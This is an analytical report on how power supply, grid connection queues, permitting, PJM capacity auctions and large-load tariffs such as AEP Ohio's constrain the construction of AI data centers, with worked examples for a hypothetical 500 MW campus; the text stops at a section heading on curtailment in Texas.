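# Electricity, permitting and local opposition as limits on AI data centers

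## How an AI data center gets land, power and water

An AI data center is a facility built mainly to house the specialized chips that train and run AI models. It consists of one or more halls of computer racks, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Before it can open, its developer needs land with the right zoning, a grid connection or its own power plant, permits for the site's emissions, and usually a water supply. County boards, utilities, state commissions and water authorities decide whether the developer gets these. None of these bodies has a mandate to regulate AI, and the residents who urge them to refuse talk mostly about bills, water, noise and land. But a refusal or a long delay keeps the chips from running, whatever the motive. Knowing how much these procedures hold back construction is not enough to tell how much they hold back the most capable models.

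### What the power is for

AI data centers mainly do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from data through small calculations. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes around 10²⁶ of these calculations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). In inference, the trained model answers users' requests.

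Training and inference draw power from the grid differently. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cluster as tens of thousands of chips working in lockstep on one job, so a whole site's demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW, millions of watts) within seconds. Demand from inference rises and falls smoothly with its users' waking hours.

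More computation has meant more power for a reason that fits in one line. The power *P* that a training run draws depends on its total computation *C*, on the computation *η* that the hardware gets out of each unit of energy, and on the length of the run *T*:

*P* = *C* / (*η* × *T*)

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research group Epoch AI, reports that computation for frontier training has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Each year, hardware efficiency has improved by roughly 33 percent and frontier runs have lengthened by roughly 50 percent. Dividing 4.2 by 1.33 and by 1.5 gives 2.1, which agrees with the growth in power that EPRI measured directly. Better chips and longer runs therefore accounted for a factor of two each year, and developers achieved the rest by adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes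 the growth mainly to larger clusters, the biggest of which passed 100,000 chips. Longer runs will probably help less in future. Many already last about 100 days, and EPRI cites a calculation that a run of more than 14 or 15 months achieves less than one that starts later on better hardware.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW each) in the last quarter of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It also reports that the power for training a frontier model is doubling every year. For the capacity figure, Epoch AI counted the chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold, multiplied them by their rated maximum power, and multiplied again by 2.5 for servers, networking, cooling and the rest. The result is what all those chips would need if they ran at full power at once, including any still in a warehouse awaiting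 a grid connection. EPRI had assumed only 10 GW for 2025. Even growth of 70 percent a year, the fastest in EPRI's four projections of AI capacity, explains only part of the gap between the two estimates.

The yearly doubling is based on training runs whose hardware companies have disclosed. EPRI put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained by early 2023, at 22 MW, and the site that trained xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 150 MW in 2025. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which charts Epoch AI's database, still listed the record as "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026, when another doubling from the 2025 figure would have given about 300 MW. Reduced disclosure seems a likelier explanation than slower growth, since single sites of around 1 GW now exist.

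### A 500 MW project, from land option to first chips

A hypothetical 500 MW campus is in a county where an investor-owned utility supplies the power, inside the territory of PJM, the regional grid operator for thirteen states and the District of Columbia. If the whole site draws 500 MW, about 360 to 420 MW reaches the computing hardware, based on the ratios used in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The campus would be large, but the largest site in November 2026, which Amazon and Anthropic share at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW of computing hardware. At the prices EPRI used in 2025, the campus would cost about $18 billion, roughly half of it for chips, so leaving it idle for months would be expensive.

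The developer first secures the right to use a site, known as site control, by buying the land, leasing it or paying for an option that reserves it while the studies are under way. At this point, only the landowner can refuse. An option costs little compared with the campus, so a developer can hold options on several sites and request power at more than one.

The county or city decides zoning, and the utility and PJM have no vote. If the local ordinance already allows data centers on that land, planning staff check the drawings and approve them. Otherwise the developer must ask for a rezoning or a special permit, a planning commission holds a hearing, and the elected board votes. The board can refuse, or attach conditions on noise, height and distance from homes. Neighbors can sue, and in some states voters can force a referendum.

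Meanwhile the utility runs a load study to find out whether the area's lines and substations can carry another 500 MW in the worst hour of the year. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The utility takes what the equipment can carry without overheating, subtracts what other customers have already claimed, and compares the remainder with the new customer's highest demand. PJM examines the effects on the wider network. Utilities have an obligation to serve, as Bashir and colleagues note, so they rarely refuse outright. Instead they give the developer a connection date, perhaps years away, after a new line is built.

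Requests for power have grown faster than utilities can hire staff to handle them. In Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026), a data center builder said developers used to request 10 or 20 MW and now request hundreds. An executive of Pacific Gas and Electric said the company could not hire transmission planners fast enough.

Even after a study is complete, the utility is not committed to supplying power until it signs a service agreement with the developer. The agreement sets how many megawatts the utility will supply, when supply starts, and what the developer owes if it leaves early or never takes power. It also specifies whether service is firm, which the utility must always supply, or interruptible, which the utility may cut when the grid is under stress. The state utility commission approves the tariff behind the agreement,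 or a special contract outside that tariff, and can reject terms that shift costs onto other customers.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states choose power plants, decide where loads connect and regulate retail sales. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large loads, which it defined as single sites of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts. The law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes the terms. FERC found that studying a large load should take 60 to 90 days, but some operators take about nine months. It also called for credit guarantees so that other customers do not pay for upgrades if a data center is never built. It claimed no new authority over the connections themselves.

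In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads because a rule to curtail large loads without matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single year (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). The first application window would open only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The other five operators also filed proposals, but these don't form a common national tariff, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), so the rules for developers would differ by region.

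With the agreement signed, the utility orders transformers and builds the substation and any new line. A high-voltage line generally needs a certificate from the state commission, and landowners along the route can fight it there and in court. This stage is often the longest. Song and colleagues report that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years, though waits differ greatly between countries. They also cite the International Energy Agency, which found that delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. As a result, some data centers are finished before they can be connected to the grid.

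Developers seek air and water permits at the same time. Backup diesel generators need an air permit, as do gas turbines if the site makes its own power. The state environmental agency usually issues the permit under the federal Clean Air Act, and it can refuse the permit or limit the hours of operation. Neighbors can challenge the permit. In Memphis, Ostrovsky writes, xAI hastily assembled gas turbines for its Colossus 1 site, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby then spiked.

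A data center gets its water from a local utility, or from a river or aquifer subject to any state withdrawal rules. The amount it needs depends on the cooling method. A water supplier can stall a project by itself. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended supply to one data center for twelve months.

Construction is the step the developer controls best. County inspectors can halt the work and suppliers can delay it, but Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can be built in two years or less. At the end, the developer and the grid company test the connection, and the first chips start running. A project's time to power is the time from its approval to the day those first chips run. Epoch AI notes that sites of this size come online in stages, and New Carlisle has reached little more than half of the 1,925 MW planned for 2028.

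### When a limit binds

A limit is binding if loosening it, with everything else unchanged, would let the developer build more capacity or build it sooner. A project can face many possible vetoes without any of them slowing it.

Suppose the 500 MW campus will have its permits in March 2028, its chips in September 2028 and its power in June 2029. It needs all three, so it can't start until June 2029.

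| Case | Permits | Chips | Power | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Mar 2028 | Sep 2028 | Jun 2029 | Jun 2029 |
| Permits a year later | Mar 2029 | Sep 2028 | Jun 2029 | Jun 2029 |
| Chips six months sooner | Mar 2028 | Mar 2028 | Jun 2029 | Jun 2029 |
| Power six months sooner | Mar 2028 | Sep 2028 | Dec 2028 | Dec 2028 |
| Power a year sooner | Mar 2028 | Sep 2028 | Jun 2028 | Sep 2028 |

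In the original plan, only the wait for power determines when the data center can start running. If the county took another year to issue the permits, the developer would pay more in legal fees but lose no computing time. Connecting the site to power twelve months earlier would gain only nine months of computing time, because the site would then have to wait for chips.

The example treats the three dates as independent, but often they are not. If the utility will not order transformers until the county has rezoned the land, a one-year zoning delay pushes the power date to June 2030. Zoning then limits how soon the data center can open, even though the rezoning is due before the power.

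Which constraint matters most also depends on whether the question concerns one campus or the whole industry. Makholm and Olive, two consultants whose article Mondaq summarizes in *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, consider electricity a tighter constraint than land or water, but their comparison leaves out chips and money. Ostrovsky agrees that grid connections have been a bottleneck, but expects companies that can pay for chips to find power too, since energy costs little compared with hardware. These views are compatible because a slow grid connection can hold back one campus while chip supply limits total capacity worldwide, in which case the chips go to another campus.

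### Cancellation, delay, redesign and displacement

A data center reported as "blocked" may have been canceled, delayed, redesigned or displaced. Telling these outcomes apart requires asking what the developer would have built without the obstacle. If the project is canceled, the capacity is never built anywhere. If it is delayed, the same campus opens later. If it is redesigned, it opens on the same site in another form, such as a smaller campus or one with its own gas plant or interruptible power service. If it is displaced, the capacity is built elsewhere, whether in the next county or abroad. Cancellation and displacement look the same to neighbors because the site stays undeveloped in both cases, but cancellation reduces the world's AI computing capacity, while displacement leaves it roughly unchanged.

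One refusal can cause displacement, cancellation and delay at once. Suppose a county rejects a 500 MW campus, and the developer builds 300 MW in another state a year later than planned and drops the rest. Then 60 percent of the project is displaced and 40 percent is canceled, and the displaced part is also delayed. This split holds only if the developer would not have built those 300 MW anyway. Counting withdrawn projects can overstate cancellations. If a developer files the same project in five places and builds it in one, the count shows four cancellations even though no planned capacity was lost. FERC's June orders would make customers disclose such duplicate requests.

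### The share that frontier training takes

A limit on data centers does not necessarily limit frontier training, which produces the most capable new models. A 150 MW training run would use 0.5% of Epoch AI's 30 GW. Frontier training's total share is larger, because several companies train at the same time and each final run follows many experiments. Ostrovsky reports that final runs took less than a quarter of research computing at three developers, including OpenAI. Epoch AI, in its summary of the work with EPRI, split AI power demand roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Our World in Data thinks inference probably uses most of the energy, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to determine the split.

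On any of these estimates, a company short of power can keep its main training run going by rationing inference, raising prices or delaying experiments. A cut of 3 GW, a tenth of the 2025 total, equals the power used by twenty 150 MW training runs, but all twenty could continue if companies cut other uses instead.

A utility that turns away only the largest connections might delay training while inference continues in smaller buildings. Bashir and colleagues count training sites in the dozens and inference sites in the hundreds, with the training sites much larger. Splitting a training run between sites would reduce the delay, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

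## What grid connection queues show about waiting times and real demand

A connection queue is the list of customers or power plants waiting for a utility or grid operator to study and approve their link to the grid. The longest customer queues are hard to take as literal measures of demand. Large customers in Texas had requested about 474 GW as of June 2026, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). That total is more than five times the highest demand ever served by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which Pablo Vegas heads and which operates the grid for most of the state. The data center portion, roughly 427 GW, is about fourteen times Epoch AI's estimate for all AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025.

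Thomas Gleeson, the chair of Texas's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The reported waiting times, which begin with the load study, are more credible than the gigawatts requested.

### Inside a load study

Checking spare line capacity, as Song and colleagues describe, is only one part of the work. In a load-flow study, engineers model the network on a computer, add the new campus at its full draw, and calculate the power on every line and the voltage at every substation. They repeat this with one line or power plant out of service at a time, because the grid has to keep working after such a loss. If a line would overheat in any of these cases, the grid needs an upgrade before the campus can draw its full power.

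Texas also requires short-circuit and stability studies, according to Compute Law Blog. The short-circuit study checks whether circuit breakers can interrupt the surge of current that a fault causes. The stability study simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether voltage and frequency recover.

Sudden disconnections of data centers have become a practical concern for grid stability. Utility Dive (2026) reports that on July 22, 2026, a fault on one line in northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 3,800 MW to disconnect, the largest such event in PJM's history. The grid's equipment cleared the fault normally, and PJM believes the data centers' protection systems were too sensitive. ERCOT has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load dropped off. It now requires developers to supply a dynamic model of each campus, which simulates how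 the equipment responds to a disturbance.

None of these calculations takes years, and FERC thinks 60 to 90 days should be enough. But each study depends on assumptions about who else will connect. Suppose an area has room for 600 MW, and three projects apply in order: A for 400 MW, B for 500 MW and C for 300 MW. A fits, but B needs more than the remaining 200 MW, so the utility plans a new line for B that also leaves room for C. Then A drops out, which makes the studies for both B and C wrong. B now fits without the new line, but only 100 MW remains, so C needs an upgrade it didn't need before.

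ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, built its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. By the time a developer finished its studies, other projects had joined the queue and made the results out of date.

In June 2026 the Texas commission approved a plan for ERCOT to study qualifying loads of 75 MW or more together instead of one by one. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* describes the change as a response to the volume of requests. In the first round, called Batch Zero, each project will get a yearly allocation of megawatts for 2028 to 2032 and a list of the upgrades it depends on. ERCOT had planned to finish the study by April 9, 2027, but it will miss that date because the governor paused new connections for an audit of data center projects. ERCOT expects a final transmission plan in the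 fall of 2027.

Construction follows the study, and manufacturers of large transformers and high-voltage breakers have backlogs of several years. New transmission lines also take years, even in Texas, which builds quickly. In December 2025 the Texas utility Oncor applied to build a 180-mile, 765-kilovolt line, which it hopes to energize by December 2028, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) therefore warns applicants that they may not get their full load on the date they request.

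### Two Texas queues of almost the same size

Reports often confuse the queue of customers with the queue of power plants, and the two are easier to confuse in Texas now that they are nearly the same size. Vegas put the power plant queue at 462.8 GW on June 30, 2026, 11 GW less than the customer queue. In December 2025, the customer queue was 233 GW and the power plant queue was 432 GW, according to Utility Dive.

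Although the totals are similar, Texas may not have enough supply on the way to meet the requested demand. Batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it, make up 37 percent of the power plant queue, and solar makes up another 35 percent. PJM credits solar with only about 13 percent of its rated capacity when it plans for the hours of greatest risk. At that rate, which is only a rough guide for Texas, the 162 GW of solar in the queue would provide about 21 GW of dependable supply. Many of the proposed power plants are speculative too.

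### How far the Texas requests have progressed

A breakdown of the customer queue by stage is more informative than its total. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives these figures from ERCOT's April 2026 report:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
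| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

For nearly three quarters of the total, ERCOT had no study to review, and in many cases only minimal information, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. The developer or the local utility may be causing the delay at that stage, so it is weak evidence of how quickly ERCOT works.

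ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) bases its "observed energized" figure of 5.9 GW on each project's highest draw to date. Projects peak at different times, so their combined draw at any one moment is lower. The figure also includes cryptocurrency mines and other large customers, so it is not a measure of AI capacity.

Most of these requests are too recent for anyone to have built the project, so the 1.3 percent energized so far is not a success rate. A single utility can also change the total in weeks. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes a jump in the spring to a wave of requests that Oncor submitted. When the queue grows that fast, the energized share falls even if every project is real. Calculating a success rate would require following all the requests from one year until their developers finished or gave up.

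Batch Zero gives a stricter but still generous count of demand, because eligibility only gets a project into the study. In late July Vegas reported that projects totaling about 205 GW were eligible, while 274 GW of projects had no qualifying study and another 20 GW lacked a dynamic model. If all the eligible projects ran at once on top of existing demand, the total would be more than triple ERCOT's record of a little over 90 GW.

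Signed contracts are another measure of demand. According to Data Center Frontier, the utility AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88 percent of it from data centers and crypto mines. The 41 GW total is nearly twice the 22 GW that had met ERCOT's planning requirements across the whole state in April. A contract can therefore come well before the grid operator has found capacity for the load, and AEP says the timing depends on available resources.

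Far less load is near the end of the process. In August, 17 large loads in ERCOT, mostly data centers, had passed every stage except final approval to energize, according to Utility Dive. They would take around five years to reach their peak demand of about 6.6 GW. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports that BNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the governor's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, about a tenth of the 474 GW queue. BNEF's estimate seems a better guide than the full queue to the projects that a delay would hurt, though it is not a forecast of what Texas will build.

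The audit may narrow the range. ERCOT sent over 250 questions to the developers of each of more than 400 projects, and 95 percent had responded by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on ERCOT's summary.

### A long queue does not mean a long wait

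Customers in PJM apply to their local utility for a grid connection, so each utility reports its own figures. PPL Electric, in Pennsylvania, reported about 20.7 GW of potential data center load with signed service agreements in August 2026, while FirstEnergy's utilities in the same state reported contracts for nearly 1 GW, according to Utility Dive. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM thinks data center demand could grow by 70 GW across its whole region by 2038. PPL's agreements alone would cover about 30 percent of that growth, so either an unusually large share of it will go to one part of Pennsylvania or many of the agreements will never become running data centers. Neither utility's total shows how much of the load is already receiving power.

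Waiting times vary much more than the size of the pipeline would suggest. Song and colleagues compare the time from planning to connection in several markets:

| Market | Operating (GW) | Planned (GW) | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11.3 | 37.5 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5 |
| Dallas | 1.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Tokyo | 1.2 | 1.7 | 10 |

Atlanta and Dallas have the same operating and planned capacity, but the wait in Atlanta is twice as long. Tokyo has by far the smallest pipeline and the longest wait. The wait seems to depend on how much spare capacity the local grid has and how fast the utility can add more. A queue can also be short because the grid operator has stopped taking applications, as operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Alberta have done.

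These lead times are estimates for whole markets, not measurements of finished projects. The Dallas figure may already be too low for a new applicant, because a project that missed Batch Zero has to wait for the next batch, which ERCOT hopes to launch around June 2027, and then for the results and the upgrades.

### One campus, four requests

Suppose a developer wants to build a single 500 MW campus and doesn't know where it can get power first. It applies to two utilities in Texas, one in Ohio and one in Georgia. The four queues then show 2 GW of demand, four times what the campus would use.

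Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. ERCOT could therefore recognize that the two Texas requests are for one campus and count 500 MW instead of 1,000. But a national total of the queues would still include 1,500 MW, because the Texas rule does not cover the requests in Ohio and Georgia.

The Ohio utility then offers the earliest date, so the developer signs there and withdraws its other three requests. In the queue records, 1,500 of the 2,000 MW requested is listed as withdrawn, a failure rate of 75 percent, although the developer is building everything it planned. The withdrawals may also force the other three utilities to restudy their remaining projects.

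Disclosure cannot catch every kind of double counting. If an AI company wants to lease 500 MW and three rival developers each request 500 MW hoping to win the lease, the queues record 1,500 MW even though no developer has filed twice. Deposits make such requests more expensive, but a developer may still find one worthwhile for a chance at a lease of that size.

There is no reliable figure for how much to discount the queue. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT considered scaling down its forecast by the share of past computing projects that had come online as expected, but recommended using the loads that qualify for Batch Zero instead. That seems sensible, since completion rates from a queue of 50 projects may not hold for one of several hundred.

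Queues can also miss demand, because a campus that never asks for a grid connection may not appear in them. Data centers in Texas have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas generation, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

A queue record is reasonable evidence of how long an applicant in a particular area can expect to wait and how much power developers say they want, but it is poor evidence of real demand. It also cannot measure lost AI capacity, because it doesn't show why developers withdrew.

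### What PJM's capacity auctions add

Prices offer a partial check, because money changes hands. Through capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available during a future year and some customers to cut their use when asked. PJM (2026) announced that the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, reached its price cap of $325 per megawatt per day and still left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 MW short. These were the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the region as a whole missed the requirement. PJM would have to run with thinner reserves as a result, though blackouts would not necessarily follow.

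The capped price understates the scarcity. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and total charges about $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, according to a PJM simulation that POWER Magazine describes.

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the latest capacity auction's charges to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Over the last four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. The monitor compares the actual charges with what they would have been without existing and forecast data center load. Because the price cap limits how high the actual price can go, it also limits the difference the monitor can attribute to data centers. The lower share in the latest auction therefore doesn't mean that data centers have become less important.

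PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so an inflated forecast would raise prices before anyone built the data centers. The auctions are therefore not fully independent of the problem with the queues. The market's design may also be at fault. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) points out that PJM itself called its current market incompatible with adequate supply, in part because the auction fixes a price for only one year. Investors in a new power plant need revenue for much longer.

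Still, two shortfalls in a row are good evidence that PJM lacks power plants. They are weaker evidence about the wait for wires and substations, which can delay a campus even where generation is plentiful. The capacity price is also too low to deter many developers, so the utility has to make them wait. At $325 per megawatt per day, 500 MW of capacity costs about $59 million a year, roughly 0.3 percent of the $18 billion that the hypothetical campus would cost to build.

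### Is power the main limit on US AI?

Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that electricity is constraining US AI data centers. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, whose data run to early 2025, calls it the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. The paper cites waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and says that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. It also points to xAI's gas generators in Memphis, which cost far more to run than a large grid-connected plant.

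The queue records support part of this. Seven years matches the lead time that Song and colleagues give for Virginia, and the auctions since then have confirmed the paper's warning that reserves in PJM were thinning. But a seven-year wait in Virginia holds back US capacity only if developers insist on building there. For frontier training, the shortest acceptable wait in the country matters more than the longest, because data centers for training don't need to be near users. The same CSIS paper reports that these data centers were already moving to states with faster access to power, such as Louisiana and Mississippi.

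The claim about idle chips is the stronger argument, because it would show that a lack of power was keeping companies from using chips they had already paid for. That may well have been true of some companies in early 2025. The claim is harder to apply to the whole country in 2026, when Utility Dive reported that projected load growth was far outstripping the supply of chips. If there are too few chips for all the planned data centers, connecting them all sooner would leave some empty.

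Maryam Cope's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, published by CSIS, goes further and states that power rather than silicon sets the upper bound on how quickly companies can deploy new AI computing. Cope uses no queue data. She relies on the physics of chips, whose energy use no longer falls automatically as transistors shrink, and on a warning from ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, that energy use could cap training. Her central idea is that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. That is plausible, but it does not single out power as the limit, since better efficiency would also raise capability. ASML's warning is about what could happen if the industry fails to deal with cost and power, so it does not show that power is the upper bound now.

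US data centers are still growing quickly. Goldman Sachs expects their power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to Utility Dive. CSIS could still be right, because capacity can double despite a real limit if developers would otherwise have tripled it. Queue data can't show whether they would have. Inventories of chips waiting for power and of powered halls waiting for chips could, but companies rarely publish them.

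## Early results from large-load tariffs, curtailment rules and connection reform

A developer can ask for 500 MW at little cost, which is one reason connection queues are so long. Utilities and regulators have responded by charging more for a place in the queue, requiring large customers to use less power during the few hours when the grid is short of it, and speeding up connection studies. They mostly wanted to protect other customers from higher bills and blackouts. But keeping speculative projects out of the queue can also get serious projects connected sooner, as early evidence from Ohio suggests.

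### How Ohio's tariff shrank the queue

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing new data center customers in central Ohio in 2023 because the lines bringing power into the area had no spare capacity. By the summer of 2025, it had inquiries from 50 customers totaling 30 GW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). The combined peak demand of all its Ohio customers has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

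In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium and introduce a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large customers (PUCO, 2025). The commission adopted a settlement that AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state's consumer advocate) and others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed it and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Counsel signed the adopted settlement, so its account of the alternative is not neutral.

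The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the terms, which work out as follows for a 500 MW campus that takes four years to reach full power:

| Term | Rule | 500 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | 85% of contracted power | $34.7 million a year |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of ramp-up, plus 8 | 12 years |
| Exit fee | 36 months of minimum payments, available from the end of year 9 | $104 million |
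| Collateral | Half of all minimum payments over the contract | About $188 million |

Suppose the campus never draws more than 250 MW, half of what it contracted for. Once the ramp-up is over, AEP Ohio bills it for 425 MW anyway. At the rates AEP Ohio (2026) published for September, a customer connected directly to the transmission system pays $6.74 per kilowatt each month and fixed charges of $26,800 a month:

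425,000 × $6.74 × 12 + $26,800 × 12 ≈ $34.7 million a year

If AEP Ohio billed only for the 250 MW, the total would be about $20.5 million, so the unused capacity costs the customer an extra $14 million a year. These sums leave out the electricity itself and several other charges, so the bill, exit fee and collateral would all be higher.

Leaving at the end of year 9 saves the customer nothing on minimum payments, because the exit fee equals the three years of minimum payments still owed under the contract. Under a separate agreement, the customer must repay all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels the project, or delays it by more than a year, before the connection is ready.

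Collateral requirements affect developers more unevenly. AEP Ohio waives collateral for a company with a credit rating of at least A- and cash of more than ten times the required amount, or about $1.9 billion in this case. The largest technology companies should qualify easily, but a small developer with an option on some farmland would need a guarantor, backing from a bank or the cash itself.

Requests fell at each step, as New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026) reports:

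| Step | MW | Share of initial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | Over 30,000 | 100% |
| Applied for a formal study, September 2025 | 13,023 | 43% |
| Signed a contract, February 2026 | 5,642 | 19% |

AEP Ohio says speculative projects dropped out once they had to make financial commitments (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). This probably explains the first drop. To stay in the queue, a developer needed control of a site and had to pay a study fee of at most $100,000, less than a thousandth of one percent of the cost of an $18 billion campus. Developers who would not pay that much were probably far from starting construction, although the later contract terms may have deterred some of them.

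The second drop is harder to interpret because by then developers knew when power would be available as well as the price. In a November 2025 letter, AEP Ohio (2025) told them that none of the 13 GW could receive power until a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana, or something comparable, was finished around the end of 2031. A third of the load needed a further upgrade, which the utility tentatively scheduled for 2033. Developers who then declined to sign may have objected to the collateral or to the six-year wait, and the totals don't show which. New Project Media gives in-service dates "by 2030" for the signed projects, which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

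### Who gains when other projects drop out

The withdrawals in Ohio probably helped the projects that stayed. AEP Ohio had placed the first 5,455 MW of central Ohio requests in a group due to get power in 2031, and the remaining 4,353 MW in a group due to get it in 2033. Customers in central Ohio signed for only 4,842 MW. On totals alone, all of that fits in the earlier group, so a project that had expected power in 2033 could get it one or two years sooner. AEP Ohio had told customers that if others didn't sign, it would look for chances to move projects to the earlier group, in queue order. The totals are only a rough guide, since projects from other utilities share the same lines and PJM's studies could still find that more upgrades are needed.

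The tariff also ended a moratorium that had barred new customers in central Ohio from signing service agreements. It allowed more AI construction than the moratorium had, though not more than a grid with room for everyone would have.

In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, warns that AEP Ohio risks driving data centers to other states. Some of the missing 24 GW has probably gone elsewhere, but the Ohio records can't show how much. Part of it was probably duplicate requests for campuses planned in other states.

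Ohio's manufacturers complain that the tariff filters out too little demand, because an inflated forecast raises the capacity prices they pay. Their association argued in early February that AEP Ohio's 13 GW forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Later that month, the signed total was more than 7 GW below the forecast, so the manufacturers seem to have been right and, if anything, too cautious.

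The tariff still covers less than a third of the contracted load. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before it took effect, and those customers have to pay for only 60 percent of their contracted power. The new contracts bring the total to 17,861 MW, well above the most the utility's customers have ever drawn at once.

The tariff is a minor cost for a well-funded AI campus. If half of the $18 billion goes on chips that last five years, the chips cost about $1.8 billion a year, roughly fifty times the $35 million minimum annual payment. Their owner would willingly pay that minimum to have them running sooner.

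### The House bill on who pays for grid upgrades

Ohio's minimum payment covers wires, and AEP Ohio owns no power plants. A data center can therefore pay its bill in full and still raise the capacity prices that everyone in PJM pays. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would address part of that gap by proposing a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission upgrades needed to serve them.

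The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52 to 0 in July 2026 (E&E News, *House committee approves data center energy bill*), and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16 (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, 2026). The bill's standard covers new electricity agreements for sites of at least 100 MW and calls for financial guarantees before construction starts. State regulators would have to consider the standard, generally within two years, but could reject it (ConsumerAffairs, *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*). Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, called it "basically a voluntary structure" (ExecutiveGov, *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs*, 2026).

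ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026). In March 2026, major technology companies signed a White House pledge to cover the full cost of energy and infrastructure for their new data centers, and the bill would put key elements of that pledge into law, according to the Office of Senator Husted (2026), who is involved with the bill in the Senate.

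Even if every state adopted the standard, it would probably not stop many AI projects. A new gas plant costs roughly $2,500 per kilowatt, so 500 MW of generation would cost about $1.25 billion, or 7 percent of the price of the campus. A developer might pay more than that to avoid a long wait.

### Curtailment in Texas

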